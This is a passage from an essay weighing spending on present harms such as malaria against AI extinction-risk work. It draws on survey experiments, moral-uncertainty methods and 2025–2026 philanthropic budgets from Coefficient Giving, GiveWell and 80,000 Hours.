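| Impact, out of 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but only the first is statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (adjusted *P* = 0.051) and didn't recur in the larger third study. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. If reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, the effect is too small or too unreliable for these experiments to find consistently.

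The experiments' ratings can't show what people would sacrifice if they had to choose, because someone who gives extinction a higher score doesn't have to give bias a lower one. Reading a handful of headlines is also a poor approximation of months of news coverage. Despite these limits, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes herself was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

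### Did money and laws follow the headlines?

There is less evidence about institutions than about opinion. Häggström reports a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems, but this is also a finding about opinion. Häggström also discusses an analysis, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023, that looked for signs of displacement in policy, internet searches, social media followings and grants.

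On policy, the analysis cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses even though it followed the surge in talk of extinction. The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the critics' account better, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said they chose that focus because other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with current harms.

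The search data showed no clear pattern. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about AI and copyright, and with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against biased AI. For most topics the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. The estimates account for changes in general interest in AI but assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is probably untrue, according to the analysis itself.

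Grants are more informative, because the critics said they were losing funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, roughly quadrupling its yearly support. Ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. But foundations take months to approve grants, so some of these decisions probably began before the open letter. The figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding, though they can't show how much the same organisations would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

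Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine each premise of the distraction argument and find the argument largely unsupported. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) They also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. In that state, at least, legislation on present harms was more successful. For the wider trend they rely on the same 2023 analysis, so their conclusion does little to confirm it independently.

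They also concede that some distraction is possible. A regulator who worries about bias might require developers to remove prejudiced material from their training data, while one who worries about extinction might think this achieves nothing. Both could be equally concerned by the same reports and still want staff to do different things.

Critics kept making this charge after the events of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". They also cite a 2024 post in which Thorstad argued that companies talk about extinction to look responsible while deflecting attention from the harm they cause, and that politicians do it to cover their own failures. A more recent version of the charge is about who sets the agenda. According to *Anthropomorphism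 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented.

A survey of the public can't test whether concern about extinction draws funding, expertise and regulatory attention away from present harms. Voters might worry about bias as much as ever while a minister who has met only people worried about extinction gives a new institute the year's whole budget, a university hires three researchers on loss of control and none on discrimination, or a parliamentary committee spends its only free month on a bill about superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves these other effects open. To settle those, researchers would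 need to follow budgets, job advertisements and legislative timetables over several years, and compare them with what would have happened otherwise.

### Knowledge, attention, staff, time and money

The two aims don't compete for things that one person can use without leaving less for others. Once scientists find a way to develop vaccines faster, a country fighting influenza can use the method without taking it from a country preparing for an engineered plague. The same is true of a sewage test that screens for every pathogen at once. Funders must pay for the research and the test, but they don't have to decide afterwards which aim each will serve.

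The two aims seem to compete only weakly, if at all, for public concern. The experiments found no consistent loss of concern about present harms, and people often become interested in a whole subject through its most dramatic part. The aims can still compete for attention in particular places, because a front page has room for one main story and a summit has a limited number of sessions.

Skilled people and officials' time are scarce in the short run. An inspector who spends the week testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology can't spend it testing a hiring system for discrimination. A government can hire more inspectors, and may be more willing to if voters are worried about several dangers at once. The conflict should therefore ease over a few years, though more slowly where the work takes rare skills.

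In AI development, the conflict over timing depends on whether safety work has to come first. Safety work delays nothing if researchers can do it while others use the system to look for cures. But if the system is too dangerous to use until they finish, patients have to wait.

The conflict is hardest to avoid when the two aims compete for money. A larger budget can pay for more bed nets and more research on extinction, but each additional dollar can buy only one of them. People alive today lose little if an AI company funds safety research from profits that would otherwise have gone to shareholders, but they lose a great deal if a foundation funds it by ending a malaria programme. A donor who cares about both aims can start with work that serves both well, but once other funders have paid for the best of that work, the donor still has to choose between helping people now and reducing the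 risk of extinction.

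## How can resources be divided while the moral question is unsettled?

Many donors don't know whether extinction would be bad only because it would kill people or also because it would prevent later lives. A donor with the $100 million fund might give 90% credence to the person-affecting view and 10% to the impersonal view. The donor can fund bed nets, which would save 20,000 people, or AI safety work, which on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures would save an expected 8,200 present lives and add 100 million future ones. Nets do more than twice as much good as AI safety work on the person-affecting view, but AI safety work does 5,000 times as much good as nets on the impersonal view.

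The donor could act on whichever view seems more likely to be true, a rule philosophers call "my favourite theory". The donor would then spend the whole fund on nets. But the rule would give the same result if the donor were only 51% confident in the person-affecting view, and a 49% chance of being wrong seems too large to ignore.

### Multiplying confidence by stakes

Another approach treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The donor scores each option on each view, multiplies the scores by the credences and adds them up. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours it. Nets score 20,000 lives on both views, so their total is 20,000. The total for AI safety is

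0.9 × 8,200 + 0.1 × 100,008,200 ≈ 10 million.

AI safety scores 500 times higher than nets and receives the whole fund, even though the donor is 90% confident in a view that makes it the worse choice. Nets would score higher only if the donor's credence in the impersonal view fell below about one in 8,500. This is another form of fanaticism, like the reliance on tiny probabilities of success, except that here the small probability is that the moral view is true.

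The impersonal view doesn't always determine the best choice. If extinction risk stays at 20% a century, the same AI safety work adds only 40,000 future lives and its total falls to 12,200. The donor should then buy nets unless their credence in the impersonal view is above about 30%.

A more basic difficulty is that the calculation needs an exchange rate between the two theories. It assumed that saving a present life is worth the same on both, which is hard to justify. Someone who moves from the impersonal to the person-affecting view may stop caring about possible people and care about present people exactly as before. Or they may concentrate the same total concern on far fewer people, so that each counts for much more. If a present life were worth more than about 940 times as much on the person-affecting view as on the impersonal one, nets would be the better choice.

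Some philosophers set the exchange rate between theories based on the structure of each theory's own scores. A simple version makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size under every theory. Nets then score 0.9 and AI safety scores 0.1, so the whole fund goes to nets, which reverses the earlier answer without any new evidence about malaria or AI.

### A share for each view

A donor who is unsure which moral view is right can give each view its own budget, which avoids having to set an exchange rate between them. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor torn between a theory that favours global health and one that favours the future, and considers the proposal that she give 60% of her donations to global health charities.

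Dividing the $100 million by credence puts $90 million into nets and $10 million into AI safety. This split saves 18,820 present lives, or 94% of the number saved if the whole fund were spent according to the person-affecting view. It also adds 10 million future lives, a tenth of the number added if the whole fund were spent according to the impersonal view.

Critics can fairly call these shares arbitrary, because AI safety gets $10 million whether 10^14 or 10^10 future lives are at stake. The credences are also guesses. Nobody can show that 10% is a better guess than 5%, yet the difference moves $5 million. Some choices can't be divided at all. A government might compromise on how long to delay superintelligence, but it can't launch the system for only 90% of the population.

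Separate budgets can also waste money. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that under such budgets there may still be changes that would be better by every view's standards. Finding them would take more work on comparing causes.

The hypothetical refuge for 5,000 people is an example because it adds as many future lives per dollar as AI safety but saves almost nobody alive now. If the $10 million were allocated to the refuge, moving it to AI safety would save 820 more present people and be no worse on the impersonal view.

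### Bargaining between moral views

Such possible gains are one reason to divide resources through an imagined negotiation between the views. Bostrom (2009) described a "parliamentary model" he was developing with Toby Ord, in which each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. He said the metaphor seemed roughly right but left much undecided.

The voting rule still has to be decided. With 100 delegates and simple majority voting, the 90 who hold the person-affecting view would win every vote and spend everything on nets. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If every delegate voted for their favourite, nets would have a 90% chance of getting the whole fund and AI safety a 10% chance. Delegates who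 disliked that gamble could agree beforehand to split the money 90 to 10, which gives both sides the same expected result if every dollar does equal good.

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) examines a version in which each theory's delegates receive resources in proportion to the donor's credence in that theory and then bargain. Suppose the delegates for the impersonal theory plan to spend their $10 million on the refuge. They could offer to fund AI safety instead if the other side contributed $3 million. The table compares the results.

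| | Present lives saved | Future lives added |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: $90 million on nets, $10 million on the refuge | 18,000 | 10 million |
| Deal: $87 million on nets, $13 million on AI safety | 18,466 | 13 million |

Both sides do better with the deal. The person-affecting delegates would still gain slightly if they contributed almost $7 million, so the final amount depends on how well each side bargains. It also depends on honesty, because the impersonal delegates could bluff by talking about a refuge when they would have chosen AI safety anyway. A donor who plays both parts should notice that bluff.

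Sempere thinks adding trade to a system of separate budgets is a "hack" and suspects that the problem goes deeper. Bargaining theory offers a more systematic method. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a version of the Nash solution, which picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Each side's gain can be raised to the power of the credence in its view, so that credence serves as bargaining power.

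To run this on the fund, let *s* be the share that goes to AI safety, and measure each side's gain from the point where the other side gets everything. The donor then chooses *s* to maximise

(11,800 × (1 − *s*))^0.9 × (100,000,000 × *s*)^0.1.

The first gain is 11,800 because the nets would save that many more present people than the AI work. The answer is *s* = 0.1, or $10 million for AI safety. Replacing the 100 million with a trillion wouldn't change this answer, because it would only multiply the whole expression by a constant. So enormous stakes can't dominate the decision, and nobody has to compare stakes between theories.

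The answer depends on what happens if the talks fail. If failure means the fund goes unspent, the person-affecting side would gain something even from spending on AI safety, and the solution gives AI safety $17 million. But it isn't obvious what failure would mean when the negotiators all represent moral views that one donor is weighing.

In a 2019 version of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness, but tentatively preferred the latter. The later version does not settle which is better. Bargaining does much of what its supporters hoped, but so does maximising expected choiceworthiness if the exchange rate between theories is derived from their structure.

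### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving adopted a looser way of splitting resources when it was still called Open Philanthropy. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, which may concern facts, values or how to handle uncertainty, that favours a certain kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting substantial, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

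One of his reasons is diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk, he guessed that spending ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Imagine ten worldviews, nine of which each produce one unit of good from the first $10 million, while the best produces five. At that rate, putting $100 million into the best one yields ten units, but spreading the money evenly yields 14.

This works only when the worldviews are fairly close in value, as Karnofsky acknowledges. Suppose his guess held at every scale and the whole fund would do five times as much good if spent on AI safety as on nets. The best division would then give nets about $9 million. If it would do 500 times as much good, as in the expected choiceworthiness calculation, nets would get about $14,000.

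Karnofsky didn't accept such lopsided calculations. He was unsure about estimating expected value at all, and tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark". He also noticed that, for each worldview, some intelligent people knew the arguments and still rejected it. Their disagreement is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the worldviews are close in value.

His argument from fairness does not depend on such a comparison. He imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who becomes far richer than the rest must put some money into the others' causes. He estimates, based on diminishing returns, that the rich person's own cause would lose at most about half of what it could have achieved, while the other causes would gain a great deal.

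Nobody has actually made this agreement, however, and an impartial donor can object that investors' reason for diversifying doesn't apply to charity. Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them. A failed project doesn't ruin a donor, and the people who miss out on help don't care whether some other project succeeded. On this view, the donor should put each dollar where it is expected to do the most good. Diminishing returns may lead a large donor to support several causes, but a small donor would run out of money before the best cause ran out of good opportunities.

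Karnofsky largely agrees about small donors. He thinks splitting makes no sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. Large institutions have further reasons to split, since staff who know several fields can expand work in whichever one later looks best. A funder with ten long-shot causes can also learn more from its record than a funder with only one, which might never see a success even if its judgement was good.

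By 2018 Open Philanthropy was thinking of its capital in "buckets". Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed sizing them by considering the credence in each worldview, the total value at stake and possible fairness agreements.

The current policy puts more weight on the difficulty of comparing values. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The funder thinks they may share no common scale, so it generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard, and it calls the philosophical claim behind the policy controversial. If the claim is right, nobody can prove that a 90–10 split is worse than giving everything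 to one side or better than a 50–50 split.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from the year before, according to Alexander Berger in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Over $400 million of its grants that year were for global health and wellbeing, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). That category includes farm animals and American housing policy, so the amount for human health in poor countries was smaller.

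The table lists Coefficient Giving's figures for catastrophic risks alongside its support for GiveWell's recommendations. The figures for catastrophic risks come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Coefficient Giving's funding | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
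| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

AI and biosecurity together received $416 million in 2025, about two-fifths of the total. For 2026, the planned amounts for these two risks and for GiveWell's recommendations are close to equal. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year. The planned amounts add up to more than that, perhaps because Coefficient won't pay out every commitment immediately.

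Berger writes in his letter that Coefficient Giving still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", but a larger budget in 2026 has allowed it to expand both sides. It had planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations this year, but raised this to $1 billion in July. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge, made mainly because the funder expects much more philanthropic money to arrive soon. The funder wants to fill gaps now and help charities grow enough to use that money.

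The expected money may never come, because it depends on some very volatile assets. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the amount is about as likely to be low or zero as it is to be much larger than expected. Smith reports that much of Silicon Valley's new philanthropy would come from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. If slower AI development reduced the value of those companies, it could also reduce the money available for bed nets.

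Coefficient Giving's beliefs about AI also affect how quickly it spends on health. It expects that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid. In that case, it should spend a fixed health budget sooner, while the need is greatest.

GiveWell looks for cost-effective programmes that help people now, so it doesn't divide its money between worldviews in this way. GiveWell (2026) reports approving $418 million in 131 grants between February 2025 and January 2026, over 20% more than the year before. The $418 million counts approved grants, so it differs slightly from the $427 million that GiveWell directed in the same year. By mid-2026 it had committed over $400 million more, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

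GiveWell has more to spend, so it has lowered its funding threshold from 8 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark to 6 times. Its average grant in 2025 was 16 times as cost-effective as the benchmark and saved a life for about $5,000, so a life-saving grant at the new threshold would cost roughly $13,000 per life. At that price, $100 million would save about 7,500 people, slightly fewer than the 8,200 expected from spending it on AI safety on the cautious figures.

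But those AI figures cover only the first $1 billion of careful spending, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that this year. If later spending is a tenth as effective, the AI work would save only 820 present people, and health would still be the better choice on the person-affecting view.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate its new work on AGI, meaning AI at about human level across most fields. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and that little time remained to influence the laws and norms around it.

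The organization's scarce resource was staff time. Listing global health jobs took little of that time away from AI work, so its job board would keep them, though with a higher bar for inclusion. Researching an article about global health careers would take a writer away from AI, so the organization would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It admitted that other causes would become more neglected and that its bet on AI might fail. It also said its values hadn't changed.

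The announcement drew objections in the comments on its Effective Altruism Forum post (80,000 Hours, 2025). One commenter, who works on AI full-time and mostly accepts strong longtermism, still thought the movement's central organisations shouldn't commit to a single cause. He argued that putting existential risk first seems to require longtermism, perhaps in a fanatical form, and that less fanatical views deserve some weight. He also cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have joined if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. Existential risk was not the top cause for most of them, so 80,000 Hours might lose part of its audience.

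Another commenter cited Scott Alexander's argument that concern about extinction doesn't require longtermism. Someone replied that GiveWell's charities might still do more per dollar for people alive now. Someone else complained about the announcement's tone, which made the decision look less carefully considered than it probably was. A new 80,000 Hours employee conceded that the change could be a mistake in several ways, but wanted organisations to act on what they believe.

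A later critic said 80,000 Hours was treating the comparison of causes as finished. Koehler replied for the organisation that people and organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

Much of this dispute is about whether each organisation should diversify or only the movement as a whole. 80,000 Hours pointed out that Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers also give career advice. If such groups can serve the people 80,000 Hours no longer helps, specialising may do little harm. But if those people came to 80,000 Hours because it was the best known, many of them may never find a replacement.

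The donor with the $100 million fund has a similar problem. They want a tenth of the money to go to reducing existential risk, but they have to decide which money to count. AI and biosecurity already receive over half of the 2026 money in the table, so if the donor counted only that money, they would give the whole fund to GiveWell's programmes to bring the share closer to a tenth. If they also counted what governments spend on health in poor countries, the share for existential risk would be far below a tenth, and they would give the whole fund to AI safety.

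## How do people judge such trade-offs and those who make them?

Psychologists call it a taboo trade-off when someone exchanges something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In a tragic trade-off, both sides are sacred, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) compared reactions to taboo and tragic trade-offs in an experiment with 228 participants. Participants read about Robert, who manages care at a large hospital. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries for talented doctors. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it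 quickly, others that he found it very difficult and took a long time. They then learned what he chose and rated him and his decision. The table gives their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or the other boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants were angriest (5.71) when Robert agonised and then kept the money, and least angry (1.51) when he saved Johnny straight away. Saving Johnny after long thought didn't fully excuse him. Outrage averaged 2.45 across the two versions in which he saved Johnny, so it must have been about 3.4 when he decided slowly, if the groups were of similar size.

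Tetlock and colleagues explain this by what a comparison reveals about the person making it. Someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars is already a poor friend, even if they turn the money down. The longer Robert considers the price of Johnny's life, the more he looks like a man who might sell it. When both sides are children, taking time shows that he takes each of them seriously, and a quick decision looks callous. (The experiment always paired slowness with difficulty, so it can't tell us which of them mattered.)

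What counts as taboo varies between groups. In an earlier experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student political activists about buying and selling organs, votes and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians barely minded. Economists who use the value of a statistical life every day may forget how it sounds to others.

### Which kind is this?

People often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a tragic or routine one, according to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003). Better equipment and better doctors also save lives, for example, so Robert could describe the same decision as a choice between Johnny and the patients they would save, rather than between Johnny and money.

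The choice facing the $100 million fund is a tragic trade-off, because there are lives on both sides, but it can easily sound like a taboo one. The trustees talk about cost per life, and they weigh 20,000 patients against a small change in a probability, which is hard to picture as people. Most of the lives at stake in the longtermist's calculation also belong to people who may never exist. A listener who doesn't regard possible people as sacred may conclude that the trustees are letting children die to pay for a speculative research project.

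In the debate about AI, each side can describe its own choice as tragic and the other side's as taboo. Supporters of faster development can say that they are weighing patients' lives against the risk of extinction, and opponents can say that companies are gambling with everyone's lives for money. Both descriptions may be true of the same company, because faster development might bring both cures and profits.

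### Do people agree with Parfit?

Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which of the two differences was greater.

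Other participants saw one of four changed versions. In the first, the catastrophe struck zebras, and in the second, it left people sterile instead of killing them. The third added a reminder that humanity could recover and go on to a long future unless everyone died. In the fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who found the step to extinction worse than the step before it.

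| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who called existential risk their most important cause. All the increases among the public are statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in America.

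Parfit was right about most people, but their answers were not very stable. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long term unless something draws their attention to it. The effect of the reminder is fairly weak evidence for this, because the reminder comes close to telling participants what to answer, and it did not persuade half of the Britons and most of the Americans. Telling participants that the future would be wonderful had a much larger effect, but this gave them new information as well as asking them to reflect. Someone can care about the long term and still doubt that it will be nearly that good.

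A separate survey of 183 Americans suggests that such doubts are common. The respondents expected the future to be about as good as the present. The impersonal case for preventing extinction depends on the premise that one more happy person makes the world better. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether this is true, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"), close to the midpoint.

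Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to agree with Parfit. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that more reflection would change anyone's mind.

### Important, but behind healthcare

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how much priority people would give to preventing extinction. In one survey, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In another, 251 Americans ranked eight problems, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Participants disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other problem.

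The surveys sampled different people, but the gap is probably mainly due to how the question was asked. When a question mentions no other priorities, people can agree that extinction should come first without giving anything up, whereas in a ranking they have to move healthcare or poverty down to move extinction up.

The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median among 143 Chinese participants was 15%. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. A 5% chance of losing everyone now alive amounts to 410 million expected deaths, as many as the young children who would die in 84 years at the current rate. Few people seem to make this calculation, or to be moved by it if they do.

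Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's priorities. In one experiment, they asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority. Half were first asked the same question about a danger to a city of one million, which lowered the median answer about extinction from 20% to 9.5%. In another experiment, participants took a 10–15 minute course in calculating expected value, and most passed the exercises. Neither the city question nor the course made participants more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare and other current problems.

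One explanation is that people decide on priorities first and don't derive them from probabilities. Another is that they doubt the money would achieve much. In the first survey, 92% said humanity could lower the risk "at least slightly", but someone can believe that and still expect hospitals to make better use of the money.

Earlier survey questions may also affect people's answers. Both experiments used a scale from −3, for strongly favouring a current problem, to +3, for strongly favouring extinction. The group without the city question scored +0.54, and the group without the course scored −0.68. Both groups were Americans from the same recruitment site, surveyed two months apart. But the first group had just imagined a danger that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have made extinction seem more pressing.

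A poll on slowing AI can go wrong in the same way. If it asks only whether companies should slow down to make AI safer, people can say yes without giving anything up. They face the trade-off only if the question adds that cures might come two years later. A question would push people against slowing down if it gave the possible deaths from delay (up to 126 million on the estimate discussed earlier) but left out the possible cut in extinction risk. Poll support for a pause therefore means little without the exact wording of the question.

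### One life now or ten later

In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked 5,095 Americans to choose between saving one life today for certain and possibly saving ten lives in the future. As the future benefit became less certain, people were more likely to save the one life, especially when the ten people belonged to a more distant generation.

Part of this follows from expected value. A 5% chance of saving ten people saves half a life on average, so the certain rescue is better. The further discount for distance in time is harder to defend if a life matters equally whenever it is lived, though people may also suspect that promises about distant generations are less reliable than stated in the question.

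In four experiments with 4,698 participants, *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* found that people felt less empathy for a person suffering in the future than for one suffering now, even when they predicted the same amount of pain. Across 15 studies, *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026) found that people gave less moral concern to future generations than to marginalised groups alive today or to animals and plants.

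This ranking can shift a little. In The Akron Legal News, researchers describe three studies with more than 8,700 people in which a prompt to think about long-term consequences raised concern for future generations. The effect persisted when participants had a fixed number of points to divide. The extra points came mostly from family and friends, not from strangers or marginalised groups, so on this evidence, caring more about the future doesn't make people care less about the distant poor. But the same pattern may not hold for donations, because giving family fewer points on a questionnaire takes nothing from them, and charitable budgets rarely include the donor's family.

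Americans also seem to underestimate one another's concern for the future. The Conversation (2026) reports that they wanted government to consider people about 17 generations ahead but thought other Americans would stop at about 13. A politician who relied on what voters say about each other would therefore think the public more short-sighted than it is. These figures don't measure how much tax people would pay to benefit generations that far ahead.

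### Trust in leaders who sacrifice some to save more

*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto et al., 2021) tested how leaders' moral positions affect trust in them. In late 2020, 23,929 participants in 22 countries read about leaders who took one side in a dilemma about COVID-19, such as whether young patients should get scarce ventilators before old ones, or whether a country should send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. There were two measures of trust, and many participants completed both. In one, they rated how much they trusted the leader. In the other, they voted for a leader to look after a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money.

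People placed less trust in leaders who accepted harm to some people for the sake of a greater number, and more in leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, wherever they lived. Both results appeared in the ratings and in the votes.

A government that imprisoned biologists to prevent a plague would clearly be harming some people to protect more. How people would see a foundation that moves money from malaria to AI safety is less clear. Its director could present the decision as equal concern for everyone, including people not yet born. But the impartial leaders in the experiment wanted to help foreigners who were already alive and in danger, and people may not judge someone who wants to help future generations as favorably.

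People may simply trust those who agree with them. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) gave 930 North Americans variations on a story about a military hospital where gas is leaking into a room full of patients. A doctor can save them by letting the gas flow into another room, where it will harm a soldier. Participants learned what a partner would do and decided how much they trusted that partner with money.

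Participants who would have diverted the gas trusted a partner who agreed with them about 1.2 points more, on a five-point scale, than one who disagreed. For participants who would have refused, the difference was about 0.8 points. Increasing the number of patients saved changed trust by less than 0.2 points. Because most participants favoured diverting the gas, people who accepted the sacrifice were trusted more on average than those who refused, the opposite of the usual finding.

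Bostyn and colleagues tested only one basic story in their main study, with bonuses of at most 20 cents, but a smaller pilot with two other stories showed the same pattern. If this pattern holds for extinction, trust in a donor who puts existential risk first will depend on how many people share that priority, and Coleman's rankings suggest that most Americans don't.

### Cold donors, caring longtermists

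In seven studies, Montealegre, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Does maximizing good make people look bad?*, compared donors who consider which charity is most cost-effective with donors who empathise with the people they help. Participants judged the donors who considered cost-effectiveness less moral and less desirable as friends or partners. People also predicted this reaction accurately, so some may give less effectively to avoid it.

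This complicates the lesson of Robert's two boys. A donor who compares charities is usually weighing some people's welfare against other people's, so careful thought should look admirable, but the word "cost-effectiveness" may be enough to make the choice sound like a taboo trade-off. Participants might judge a donor who chooses AI safety over bed nets more harshly, because that donor has to calculate even more, and does so to help people who attract less empathy. This is a guess from related evidence, since the studies compare ways of choosing a charity, not donors who favour different generations.

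Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) more directly tested the charge that longtermists care less about people alive today, in *Caring for present and future generations alike*. In six studies with 4,032 participants, they used a questionnaire to identify people with longtermist beliefs and compared them with the general population. The longtermists expressed more concern for future generations, present generations, outsiders and nature, and were less inclined to dehumanise other groups.

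So longtermists don't seem to be unusually cold. But spending the $100 million fund requires choosing between causes, while a person filling in a questionnaire can rate everybody highly. A trustee might care more than most people about families in Malawi and still vote to stop buying their nets.

### Asking the people who would go without

The families who would lose those nets live mostly in poor countries, but most participants in these studies were Americans or Britons answering online surveys. Everett and colleagues included India, Brazil and South Africa, but asked about COVID-19. Coleman and colleagues' Chinese sample had 143 people.

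*Poverty and Concern for the Future* (2026) reports a survey of 123,502 people in 34 countries, in which those who saw themselves as better off felt a stronger obligation to make sacrifices for future lives, especially in less unequal countries. It also compares 144 countries and finds that poorer and more unequal ones scored lower on measures of concern for later generations and of farsighted policy. If poverty makes it harder to prioritize the future, surveys of Americans probably overstate how much people in the rest of the world would sacrifice for future generations.

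These are correlations, and richer countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways. The paper also reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,264 Americans different amounts to divide. Those who received more gave more to future generations, but not a larger share.

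## Is it better to state the conflict openly than to deny it?

Trustees who move money from bed nets to AI safety have a reason to keep quiet about it, because people get angry at anyone who seems to put a price on a child's life. But not every way of keeping quiet is dishonest.

Suppose the director of a campaign group believes that a two-year pause in AI development would let people die of diseases that AI could have cured. If she tells a journalist that nobody would die, she is lying. She could also leave those deaths out of her speeches, or argue for the pause on grounds unrelated to them, such as the danger that AI will help terrorists make pathogens. A colleague who doubts that AI will cure much might sincerely say that nobody would die because of the pause. He could be wrong, and the belief is convenient for him, but he isn't deceiving anybody.

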